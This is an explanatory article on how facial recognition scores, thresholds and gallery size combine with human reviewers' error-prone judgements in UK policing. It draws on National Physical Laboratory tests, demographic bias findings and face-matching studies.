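# Human review of facial recognition results: how machine and human uncertainty combine, and who is accountable

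## What the machine returns and why a person interprets it

Facial recognition software measures how alike two images of faces are and returns a number or a ranked set of pictures. Police forces use it to identify people in photographs, border agencies to check travellers against their passports, and phone owners to unlock their phones. In many settings, especially policing, a person then has to look at the output and judge whether the faces belong to the same individual, and somebody acts on that judgement.

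### One search of the Police National Database

The Police National Database (PND), an intelligence system through which UK police forces share their records, has had a face search since 2013. Forces and other law enforcement agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

Suppose a shop's CCTV camera films a man attacking a member of staff, and nobody recognises him. An officer takes a still from the footage to use as the probe, the image of the person the police want to identify. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) found that in most parts of Scotland a supervisor has to approve the search request, though nobody keeps a record of refusals. A trained operator then uploads the probe, which ideally shows the man's face from the front.

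The software finds the face in the image and turns its features into a set of numbers called a template. It compares this template with those of the stored images, known together as the gallery, and gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The PND's gallery consists of custody photographs, which police take of people detained at a station. The Home Office puts it at about 19 million images. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted over 19 million custody images, but the face search can reach only 16 million of them. The number of people they show is unknown because forces often hold several pictures of the same person.

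Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, describe modern templates as abstract mathematical representations, produced by neural networks that learn from example faces what to extract. A high score therefore comes without reasons that an operator could check against the photographs. The Commissioner's description of the algorithm as comparing measurements such as the distance between the eyes is a simplification that fits early systems better than current ones.

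The operator sees a candidate list, which shows the gallery images most similar to the probe, with the best match at the top and up to 50 results on the PND. The operator compares them with the still by eye, and so acts as the reviewer, the person who interprets the machine's result and judges whether two faces belong to the same person. If the reviewer finds a match, it goes to an investigator, the officer who decides what to do about it. The Home Office says that this officer looks at the faces again, considers all the available evidence and must seek corroboration, meaning evidence against the man that does not depend on his looking like the photograph. The search result itself counts as intelligence, not as evidence for a court.

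Police Scotland ran 3,813 face searches on the Police National Database in 2023–24, and 57 of them, about 1.5 percent, produced a match or a lead. Part of the reason is that the database lacks usable images of some of the people police search for. The person may never have been in custody, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner learned of a software fault that had left a sizeable portion of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 too small or too compressed for the face search to use.

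### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The PND search is an example of identification, in which software compares one face with many stored identities. Verification is the simpler task of comparing a face with one claimed identity, as when an airport gate checks a traveller against their passport photo. Both tasks produce similarity scores, and in both the operator can set a threshold above which the system reports a match.

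A threshold produces errors because pictures of different people sometimes score higher than pictures of the same person. For example, an algorithm's scores for different people might form a bell curve centred on 0.3, and its scores for two pictures of the same person another centred on 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, about 0.13 percent of comparisons between different people would score above it. These are false matches, and that percentage is the false match rate. About 2.3 percent of comparisons between pictures of the same person would score below the threshold and become missed matches.

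Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false match rate to roughly 3 in 100,000, but the system then misses 16 percent of true pairs. Lowering it to 0.5 reverses the original rates, giving a false match rate of 2.3 percent and a miss rate of 0.13 percent. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, whereas a better algorithm reduces both by moving the curves further apart.

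The number of false matches also depends on the size of the gallery. A rate of three false matches in 100,000 comparisons is a negligible risk for a gate that makes one comparison per traveller. If the same algorithm searches 180,000 stored faces at the same threshold, each search will return, on average, between five and six strangers. Identification therefore needs a higher threshold than verification to give the same protection against a false match, as Edakoth and colleagues note.

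Real systems show the same pattern. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), commissioned by the Home Office, tested the PND's algorithm, made by Cognitec, against a gallery of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the gallery held another picture of the person in the probe image, and in 3,914 it did not.

| Threshold | Person in the gallery, but the search missed them | Person not in the gallery, but the search returned someone |
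|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The right-hand column counts searches rather than single comparisons, so it is not strictly a false match rate. The probe photographs were mostly well posed and in focus, and a blurred CCTV still could shift the scores considerably. The thresholds also do not apply to other software. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology, reports a threshold of 0.6 in some live police systems, but that figure is for a different algorithm with its own scale.

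The user chooses the threshold. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) leaves it to the police to decide what balance of errors suits the operation. For PND searches, they seem to have chosen a low threshold. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the search returns the true match more than 99 percent of the time if the gallery holds one. In the table, that means a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, which is where wrong candidates start to become common. Such a setting makes sense only if a person then weeds out the wrong candidates.

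### Three jobs for a reviewer

The reviewer works through the candidate list at a desk, after the event. They compare one probe image, often of poor quality, with a page of faces that the software picked because they resemble it. The reviewer must be able to answer "none of these", which is usually the outcome according to the Scottish figures.

Confirming or rejecting a live alert is a different task. Cameras scan people in the street, and software compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police or the courts want to find. When a score passes the threshold, officers nearby receive the camera image and the watchlist picture, and decide whether they match and whether to approach. The officers have only one pair to judge, but they have little time because the person is walking away. The odds of a correct match are also different. POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live system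 raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 and that 2,067 were correct. An officer who approved every alert without looking would have been right 99.5 percent of the time but would have missed all ten errors.

Police officers in South Wales and Gwent, in Britain, do a job that falls between these two. They can photograph a person who cannot or will not give a name, and an app compares the photo with a list of known people. The officer judges the result while the person is still there.

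At an automated border gate, an official checks a traveller's identity by hand if the software does not match the traveller to the document, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* describes. Presumably most of these travellers are who they claim to be and have an old photograph or stood badly. The official can correct a missed match, but an impostor whom the gate accepts passes through without review. Review of live alerts misses the opposite error, because the officer can reject a false match but cannot recover a wanted person who set off no alert.

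### Reviewers, examiners and investigators

Practitioners use the phrase "facial comparison" only for what people do. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which drafts forensic standards under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a manual process in its dictionary entry *Facial Comparison*. The Congressional Research Service lists the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), the main source of guidance on comparing faces, among the groups that support OSAC. OSAC and FISWG divide the work among three roles. These roles appear in NIST-hosted slides on the two groups' joint projects, and OSAC's *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), a draft standard, defines them.

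A facial assessor makes a quick comparison under time pressure, usually between well-controlled images or between an image and a person who is present, at a port of entry or in the field. This is the least rigorous of the three kinds of comparison. A facial reviewer generally works through a candidate list from a recognition system to produce a lead or intelligence. A facial examiner rigorously analyzes the features to reach a conclusion, often for a court. All three are reviewers in the broad sense, since each judges whether two faces belong to one person. By these definitions, the PND operator is a facial reviewer, and the officer who gets a live alert is an assessor.

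The draft asks for training that matches each role. An assessor who uses facial recognition should demonstrate competency, meaning the necessary skills, before working alone. A facial reviewer should also show proficiency, which requires continued testing after that. Examiners need proficiency in court presentation too. These are job descriptions, not protected titles, and the International Association for Identification (IAI) offers no certification in the discipline. Scottish training seems less demanding. PND users take a two-day course, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that it covers face search but doesn't evaluate how people use it. The US draft doesn't bind a Scottish force, but the comparison shows that "specially trained" can refer to very different amounts of training.

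Examiners use morphological analysis, which OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) recommends for every role. They compare the face part by part, starting with its overall shape, then the nose and ear, then the nostrils and ear lobe, and finally scars, marks and tattoos. They may lay one image over another as an aid if both show the face from the same viewpoint. OSAC rules out measuring distances and angles in photographs because the results are inconsistent and can mislead. A second person rarely checks the opinion in assessment, may check it in review and, according to OSAC, should check it in examination.

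The investigating officer is not part of this scheme. On the PND, the officer does look at the two faces, so a second person sees the match. But the Home Office describes the operators as specially trained and does not describe the investigating officer that way. The officer's main contribution is knowledge of the rest of the case, including where the suspect was that day, what a witness saw, and whether anything else connects him to the shop.

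### Why people interpret the result

The simplest reason to have a person interpret the results is that, without a threshold, the software always returns the most similar faces in the gallery, whether or not the person in the image is among them. If that person has never been in custody, every face on the list belongs to someone else, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, and the list looks just as it would if he were on it. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, therefore describes the software as a way to reduce the number of candidates and leaves the comparison to a trained human.

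A high score does not establish identity either. It measures how alike two templates are, and two people can be very alike. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The algorithm never mistook one for the other, because each twin's own photograph scored higher, but the score between the twins fell in the range typical of two pictures of the same person. If only one of them had been in the gallery, a search for the other would probably have returned the wrong twin with a high score. Twins are an extreme case, but the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner says more generally that faces alone are not distinctive enough to prove identity to the standard a court needs.

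People can also use information that the algorithm does not. Edakoth and colleagues mention marks, scars and tattoos, which an algorithm may ignore. Reviewers can reject some candidates at a glance. The Commissioner says that candidates sometimes bear no resemblance to the probe, and gives the example of a search for an older, bald white man that returns a young black woman with a full head of hair. Candidates who do look like the probe are harder to judge, and context helps with these. In one British case the police matched CCTV footage to a custody photograph that was 14 years old, and a person who knows the date can allow for ageing.

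Human review also matters because a false match in a criminal inquiry can lead to an arrest, whereas a phone that fails to unlock wastes only a few seconds. POST reports that retrospective facial recognition played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Official bodies therefore tend to insist on human review. The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security recommend that police treat candidates only as leads and manually review the top results before focusing on one. OSAC wants live systems to operate only with a human in the loop.

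In Britain, human review is also expected to guard against demographic bias. The National Physical Laboratory found that at some thresholds the PND's algorithm wrongly returned people from some demographic groups more often than others. The Home Office procured a new algorithm and, in the meantime, pointed to visual checks by operators and investigators as the safeguard. Those checks may work, but the laboratory's study excluded the effect of operators' judgements on bias. Police Scotland could not have supplied the missing evidence, since it collects no data on how often its searches produce false positives. The Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter, which suggests that it too considers the question open.

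### Where nobody reviews

Many uses of facial recognition involve no human reviewer. A phone compares its owner's face with one stored template, and if the match fails, the owner types a passcode. The owner wants the match to succeed, typing a passcode takes little effort, and a human check would defeat the purpose. Card payments made with a phone work in much the same way.

According to POST, live systems in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024. No force could have an officer compare each passer-by with a watchlist, so officers see only the few cases that cross the threshold. Automated gates do the reverse, sending officials only the travellers whom the software fails to match. In each system, the threshold determines which matches the machine reports and also which cases a person reviews.

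Police sometimes have good reason to want people to look at fewer images. The UK's Child Abuse Image Database uses face matching to link pictures of victims and offenders across cases. People still verify the matches, but officers have to view fewer disturbing images, which the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counts as a benefit.

### Faces, fingerprints and irises

Automated fingerprint and iris matching is older than reliable face matching, and people have checked its results too. As Edakoth and colleagues observe, people have no natural ability to compare fingerprints or irises, so reviewers had to learn how. A standard training programme for fingerprint examiners that NIST hosts requires each agency to define a pass mark for every test and to keep a written record of the results for as long as it employs the examiner. OSAC has drafted a minimum curriculum for iris examiners.

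A reviewer of facial recognition results usually compares two photographs of a stranger, and people are less accurate with unfamiliar faces than with faces they know well. Ability also varies widely, from people who can hardly tell faces apart to "super-recognisers", who perform as well as trained examiners without any training. Edakoth and colleagues report that many organisations staff the job in the belief that reviewers need no special training. They trace this belief to people's confidence in recognising faces, which everyone does all day and for which the brain has specialised regions. OSAC does not accept the overall impression of a face as a method of comparison. Examiners learn to set that impression aside and compare the features one at a time, which takes training and time that many reviewers do not get.

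## Uncertainty in the machine's result

How often the reviewer sees a wrong face depends on the photographs, the number of strangers in the gallery and the match threshold the police set. The same software can make almost no mistakes in a laboratory test but return several strangers per search from a national database, so an error rate is of little use without a description of the conditions in which it was measured.

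### Bad photographs

An algorithm has to find a face before it can compare one, and sometimes it finds the wrong face. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the PND algorithm, a small extra face in the background of a picture caused a false recognition. Some of the errors that NIST (2021) counted against algorithms in its mugshot tests were also caused by the test images. When NIST removed images that should not have been included, such as profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person, every algorithm's miss rate fell.

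Police probe images are harder to clean up. Inspectors who examined British forces' searches in 2026 found officers uploading blurred photographs and images containing several faces, which made the results less reliable. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition* reports these findings, citing the Guardian.

Blur, a turned head and ageing mainly cause missed matches. A blurred or turned face produces a different template from the same person's custody photograph, so the two images get a lower similarity score. If that score falls below the threshold, the system leaves the right person off the list. Image quality can also shift the scores between photographs of different people, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, so a threshold that works for good photographs may be wrong for bad ones.

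### NIST's results by type of image

NIST runs large public tests of one-to-many search, and most of its images are better than the ones police search with. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a main dataset of 26.6 million reasonably well-controlled photographs of 12.3 million people, and three much smaller sets of less controlled pictures.

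The best algorithms almost never miss on mugshots. In 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia found the right person in 99.88 percent of searches of a 12-million gallery, according to *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. This figure doesn't count false candidates, which NIST measures separately by searching for people who are not in the gallery.

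The leading algorithm that year differed by type of image. CloudWalk led on profile mugshots, visa kiosk pictures and border photographs taken at least ten years apart. SenseTime led on webcam pictures, and NEC on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart. A police force that chose its software by the frontal mugshot table might therefore not get the best algorithm for a suspect who has aged or looked away from the camera.

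IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it came first in most of the scenarios tested in the latest round, including every type of mugshot search, the largest of them against 12 million identities. On visa and border photographs, it claims more than 40 percent fewer errors than its own 2025 entry. These are a vendor's statements about its own product, though they rest on a public test, and a first place does not show how many searches failed. None of these image types is much like a CCTV still of a man hitting a shop assistant. The closest is probably the kiosk or webcam picture, where the person is at least standing in front of the camera.

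### Look-alikes and the size of the gallery

Better software can still confuse people who look alike. The National Physical Laboratory left comparisons between the two identical twins in its test out of its error rates because twins are known to be hard to tell apart. That is reasonable in a test, but it means that even a published false positive rate of zero does not cover twins. Two unrelated people can also get a high similarity score, and a bigger gallery contains more of these look-alikes.

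Larger galleries produce more false candidates on average. Suppose a gallery holds *N* images of strangers, and each has the same probability *f* of scoring above the threshold when compared with the probe. The expected number of false candidates is then *Nf*. Each comparison has a probability of 1 − *f* of producing no false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false matches in the whole search is (1 − *f*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

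| Images in the gallery | False match rate | Expected false candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.18 | 16% |
| 19 million | 1 in 1 million | 19 | almost 100% |
| 4,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00004 | 0.004% |
| 180,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0018 | 0.2% |
| 19 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.19 | 17% |

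A false match rate of one in a million is very safe for a watchlist of 4,000, but in a gallery the size of the PND's, it produces 19 false matches per search for the reviewer to check. Even at one in 100 million, about one in six searches for a person who has never been in custody will return someone else.

The assumption of independence is wrong, which affects the last column. A stranger who has several pictures on the PND and resembles the probe in one of them will probably resemble it in the others. The expected number of false candidates stays at *Nf*, but the false candidates come in clusters, so fewer searches return any. If every stranger had three pictures that always matched together, the 17 percent in the bottom row would fall to about 6 percent. The false match rate also varies from one probe to another, so searches for some people return far more strangers than searches for others,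 which an average does not show.

With those reservations, the formula can roughly translate the PND algorithm's test results to the real database. At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7 percent of searches for absent people returned someone from about 180,000 images. That implies a false match rate of around 1.5 in 10 million, and at that rate a search of 19 million images would return about three strangers. Because the test gallery was roughly a hundredth the size of the real one, a PND operator should expect higher error rates than the test found at the same setting.

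Newer tests vary the size of the watchlist as well as the threshold. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a test with watchlists of up to 180,000 images. The laboratory checked for differences between demographic groups on watchlists of 1,800 and 18,000 images, and found no statistically significant differences at the two higher of three thresholds.

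### When the person is not in the gallery

How much a reviewer should trust a candidate depends on how often the gallery includes the person the police are looking for, and the algorithm cannot determine this.

In tests at a threshold of 0.80, the PND algorithm found 99 percent of the people who were in the gallery and returned a stranger for 2.7 percent of those who were not. If 500 of 1,000 searches are for people in the gallery, about 495 will return the right person and 14 will return only strangers, so 97 percent of the searches that return anyone will include the right person. If only 20 of the 1,000 are for people in the gallery, about 20 will return the right person and 26 will return only strangers. The share falls to 43 percent, although the software, the threshold and the scores are the same. This is one reason a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85 percent chance that the faces match.

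Some people are missing from the gallery because of technical faults, like the one that made many Scottish custody images unsearchable. FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner urged extreme caution with any attempt to uncompress those images, because an image that the police cannot fully restore may be unreliable data.

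The gallery also contains people who should not be there. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that forces had kept some custody images that their own rules required them to delete. The people in those images can still come up as false candidates.

### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

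Police forces usually describe errors as a share of all the faces a system scanned. The Western Australian Police Force does this in *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, its page about its five-month trial in 2026. Cameras on or near a marked police vehicle scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065 percent and says this reflects a high level of accuracy.

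That figure is the nine false alerts divided by the number of faces. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1 percent, or about one alert in 32. Both are correct. A shopper walking past the van would want the first figure, which is the risk that the system will wrongly pick them out. An officer looking at an alert needs the second, because the shoppers who set off no alert have no bearing on whether this one is right. Neither figure measures how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected.

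The Metropolitan Police's ten wrong alerts in 2024–25 were 0.5 percent of its alerts, while POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 percent.

The share of wrong alerts also depends on how many of the people passing the cameras are on the watchlist. If half as many people on the Australian watchlist had passed, and the software had performed as before, the same nine errors would have made up 6 percent of the alerts.

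A third denominator is the number of comparisons. The watchlist held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, so the system made roughly 5.5 billion comparisons, of which fewer than two in a billion produced a false alert. The force chose a conservative threshold, which helps to explain the low rate. But the number of false alerts was low in large part because the watchlist was small. At the same rate per comparison, a list of 19 million images would have produced around 43,000 false alerts from the same crowds.

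### Who the Police National Database search gets wrong

The National Physical Laboratory designed its test of the PND algorithm to find out whether it makes more errors for some groups than others. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the youngest from the Police Cadets. The pictures were custody-style portraits, selfies, and photographs taken indoors and outdoors with an ordinary camera or the type of smartphone officers use. The gallery consisted mainly of Metropolitan Police custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men.

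Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches and second in two more, and it could not process the remaining picture. It did very well for every group. Differences between groups appear once a threshold determines whom the system returns.

| Group | Not in the gallery, but the search returned someone (threshold 0.80) | The same at 0.75 | In the gallery, but the search missed them (threshold 0.90) |
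|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 3.2% | 7.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 38.5% | 9.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 3.8 percent of searches for women returned a stranger, compared with 1.5 percent of searches for men. The rate was 5.5 percent for Black subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 0.04 percent for White subjects. Searches for people under 42 also returned a stranger more often than searches for older people. The laboratory found all these differences statistically significant except the one between Black and Asian subjects.

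The ratio newspapers reported between the error rates for Black and White women, almost 100 to one, is much less certain than the existence of a gap. The test included 60 Black women and 82 White women, and the rate for White women is based on very few errors. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. Any value in that range is far above the rate for White women.

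No group had the worst results on every measure. Black men had few false positives at 0.80, but at 0.90 the search missed them more often than any other group. Asian men had the fewest misses and the second-highest false positive rate. Calling the algorithm "less accurate" for a group is therefore unclear without specifying the type of error, because the two types affect different people. A missed match leaves the person in the probe image unidentified. A false match can make someone in the gallery a suspect, but it doesn't harm the person in the probe image, whom the police still haven't found.

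The wrong top candidate usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so the effect also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probes followed English and Welsh arrest figures, in which White men make up about 69 percent of arrests across the six groups and Asian men about 7 percent. At a low threshold of 0.70, White men were 29 percent of the wrong top candidates and Asian men 27 percent. This calculation still assumed a gallery with equal numbers from each group. The PND presumably does not have equal numbers, and a gallery with more White men would return more of them.

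Cognitec, which makes the algorithm, says the test was of old software. The PND runs version 5.5, while the current version is 5.9. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* quotes the company as saying that upgrades since version 5.5 have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That may be true, but PND searches don't benefit from those upgrades while the database runs version 5.5.

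### The threshold goes up and comes down again

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on documents obtained from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British police forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. In response, the council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias. Forces complained that the search now gave them fewer leads, and that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The council then reversed its decision.

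According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of the inspectorate's 2026 report, the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold is now.

The documents do show that the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing potential matches from 56 percent to 14 percent, a drop of three quarters.

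It is much less clear what forces lost. In the laboratory's test, which used good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share of searches that wrongly returned someone from 2.7 to 0.2 percent, and the share of true matches found only from 99.0 to 97.4 percent. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the missing results were strangers, and the leads forces complained of losing were mostly false. But true matches from blurred CCTV score lower, so a higher threshold might have removed many of them too. The inspectorate found that both false positives and successful matches fell, according to Biometric Update. The published accounts don't include a count of how many lost candidates were the right person, which would be needed to settle the argument.

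Police Scotland's match rate of about 1.5 percent in 2023–24, before the change, gives some support to the first reading. If other forces had similarly low rates, most of the 56 percent were searches that returned only strangers. However, the gallery formula predicts that nearly every search of 19 million images at a threshold of 0.80 should return somebody, so 56 percent is lower than expected. The clustering of false candidates explains part of the difference, and poor probes, which score low against everyone, may explain more. The operational threshold may also be somewhat higher than 0.80.

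The council lowered the threshold knowing that this would return more candidates, both true and false, and which groups more of the false candidates would come from. It left reviewers to remove the false ones. Biometric Update reports that the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. This is hard to find out because forces keep poor records of their searches.

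The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for live recognition, and the Home Office has adopted it, but police can lower it without asking a judge, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's new algorithm comes from Idemia and is meant for a planned national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports the same test on this algorithm, with the same volunteers and number of searches. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922 on Idemia's scale, and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between 3,051 and 3,981 would therefore have returned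 every true match and no strangers in this test, so the algorithm would have treated every group alike.

This is a large improvement on the old algorithm, whose scores for strangers and true matches overlap. It does not prove that the error rate is zero, because the laboratory identified the gap after seeing the scores, and scores from other people's photographs could fall inside it. The twins, who were again left out of the calculation, again scored in the range of a true match, so any threshold in the gap would return one twin in a search for the other.

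Zero errors in a small gallery do not guarantee zero in a large one. The 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery involved about 700 million comparisons. If an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper limit of its probability is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Here that limit is roughly 4 in a billion, which over 19 million images still allows up to an 8 percent chance of a false candidate in each search. The real figure may be much lower. But the comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same 401 faces, so the true upper limit is higher than the one calculated here.

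Outside the gap, some differences between demographic groups return. At a threshold of 2,010, searches for absent people returned someone 5 percent of the time. The rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for White women, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, the search found 97.4 percent of Asian subjects, 95.2 percent of White subjects and 92.5 percent of Black subjects, and the higher rate for Asian subjects was statistically significant.

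The choice of setting therefore matters for the new algorithm too. The Home Office says that it will recommend a setting based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that the police can consider changing it nationally as operational policy. Forces that think the new search returns too few leads could ask for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, forces were still using the old algorithm when the inspectorate reported in November 2026. The inspectorate's deadline for the new national system is December 2027.

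## Uncertainty in the reviewer's judgement

The police rely on reviewers to reject the wrong faces that a low threshold lets through. But reviewers almost never know the people in the photographs, and people make far more mistakes with strangers' faces than everyday experience suggests.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

*Super‐recognisers in Action* (Bobak, Hancock and Bate, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which viewers of poor CCTV footage identified people they knew quickly and without effort, but performed close to chance with strangers.

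One face can look very different in two photographs because of the light, the camera, the angle, the hairstyle or the years between them. Someone who knows the face has seen it in many conditions and can look past these changes. A reviewer with two pictures of a stranger can't easily tell whether the pictures differ because of the camera or because they show two people. Bobak and colleagues note that viewers match strangers very accurately when the pose and lighting are the same in both pictures, but that their accuracy drops sharply when either changes. In *Understanding face matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2022) found a strong link between how alike two faces look and whether people judge the pair correctly. Viewers therefore have trouble with look-alikes and with two unlike pictures of one person.

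Comparing two faces is hard even when both are in view and the reviewer doesn't have to remember either. In one experiment that Bobak and colleagues cite, supermarket cashiers checked shoppers against the photographs on their credit cards. Although the cashiers knew they were in a study, they accepted 64 percent of the shoppers whose card showed someone else who looked similar, and 34 percent of those whose card showed someone who did not.

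Psychologists measure this ability with standard tests in which people say whether two photographs show the same person. Guessing scores 50 percent. The Glasgow Face Matching Test is fairly easy because the two pictures were taken only minutes apart, though with different cameras. Even so, *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* (Robertson, Noyes and colleagues, 2016) reports that 194 police trainees averaged 81.3 percent. On the Models Face Matching Test, which uses professional pictures of male models with different hair, lighting and cameras, students averaged 73.6 percent. The Kent Face Matching Test is harder still. In *Facial Identification at a Virtual Reality Airport* (2019), viewers correctly judged 68 percent of its same-person pairs and 59 percent of its different-person pairs.

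Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) report in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* that error rates usually average 20 to 30 percent for both untrained people and trained practitioners. They cite a test in which passport officers comparing live people with photo ID accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent documents and rejected 6 percent of the valid ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

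A single accuracy figure does not show which way a reviewer errs. Researchers therefore separate a reviewer's ability to tell same from different, called sensitivity or *d'*, from their leaning towards one answer, called the criterion or *c*. Let *H* be the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls "same", and *F* the share of pairs of different people that the reviewer also calls "same". Then

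*d'* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −0.5 × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0, while *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A *d'* of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The reviewer leans towards answering "same" when *c* is negative and "different" when it is positive.

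Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 pairs of different people.

| | Same person, judged "same" | Different people, judged "same" | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 93 | 31 | 2 | −0.5 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling faces apart, but B finds nine more true matches and makes 15 more false acceptances, which are judgements that two different people are the same person. An instruction to be more careful might move B's criterion to A's, just as raising an algorithm's threshold reduces false acceptances but increases missed matches, but it would not raise B's *d'*. For comparison, the imaginary algorithm with bell curves centred on 0.3 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a *d'* of 5.

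Real reviewers differ in the same way. Bobak and colleagues asked seven super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, to compare a still from a video with a line-up of ten photographs, in each of 80 trials. The man in the still appeared in half of the line-ups. Two of the seven had similar sensitivities (*d'*) of 3.11 and 3.28, but their criteria were −0.40 and 0.60. These scores correspond to the first finding the man in 39 of the 40 line-ups that included him and wrongly picking someone in five of the 40 that did not. The second found him in 34 and never picked anyone from a line-up without him. The seven had an average *d'* of 3.20, compared with 1.42 for ordinary viewers, who wrongly picked someone from 35 percent of the line-ups without the man.

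*d'* is also higher for faces the viewer knows. *Two Factors in Face Recognition* (2021) reports a *d'* of 3.00 for familiar faces and 2.06 for unfamiliar ones in a memory test. For a viewer who favours neither answer, these values correspond to error rates of about 7 percent and 15 percent.

### Candidate lists from a passport system

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reported the first test of people on candidate lists like those a working system produces. Australian passport officers check each applicant's face against existing passports, in case the applicant already holds one under another name. The researchers ran real application photographs through software from Cognitec, whose algorithm the PND also uses. For each photograph, the software returned the eight most similar pictures from more than a million passport pictures.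 In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with the applicant's previous passport photograph, which was about ten years old for adults and six for younger people. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists, with no time limit per list and no feedback. They were wrong on 55 percent of lists for adults in their forties, 59 percent for people aged 14 to 22, and 61 percent for children aged 6 to 13. The students were less likely to find a child's earlier photograph than an adult's because children's faces change so much as they grow.

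The students scored less than 50 percent, which is the score they would have got by answering "not there" every time, because half of the lists did not contain the applicant. So they picked a stranger from lists without the applicant more often than they found the applicant in the other lists.

The second experiment compared 24 passport officers who review such lists at work with seven specialist examiners from the same office and 48 untrained people. Each person judged 180 lists, with 18 seconds per list. The officers had been in the job for an average of eight years and checked about 60 lists per working day. The officers got 48.1 percent right, almost the same as the untrained group's 47.6 percent, while the examiners got 69.1 percent right.

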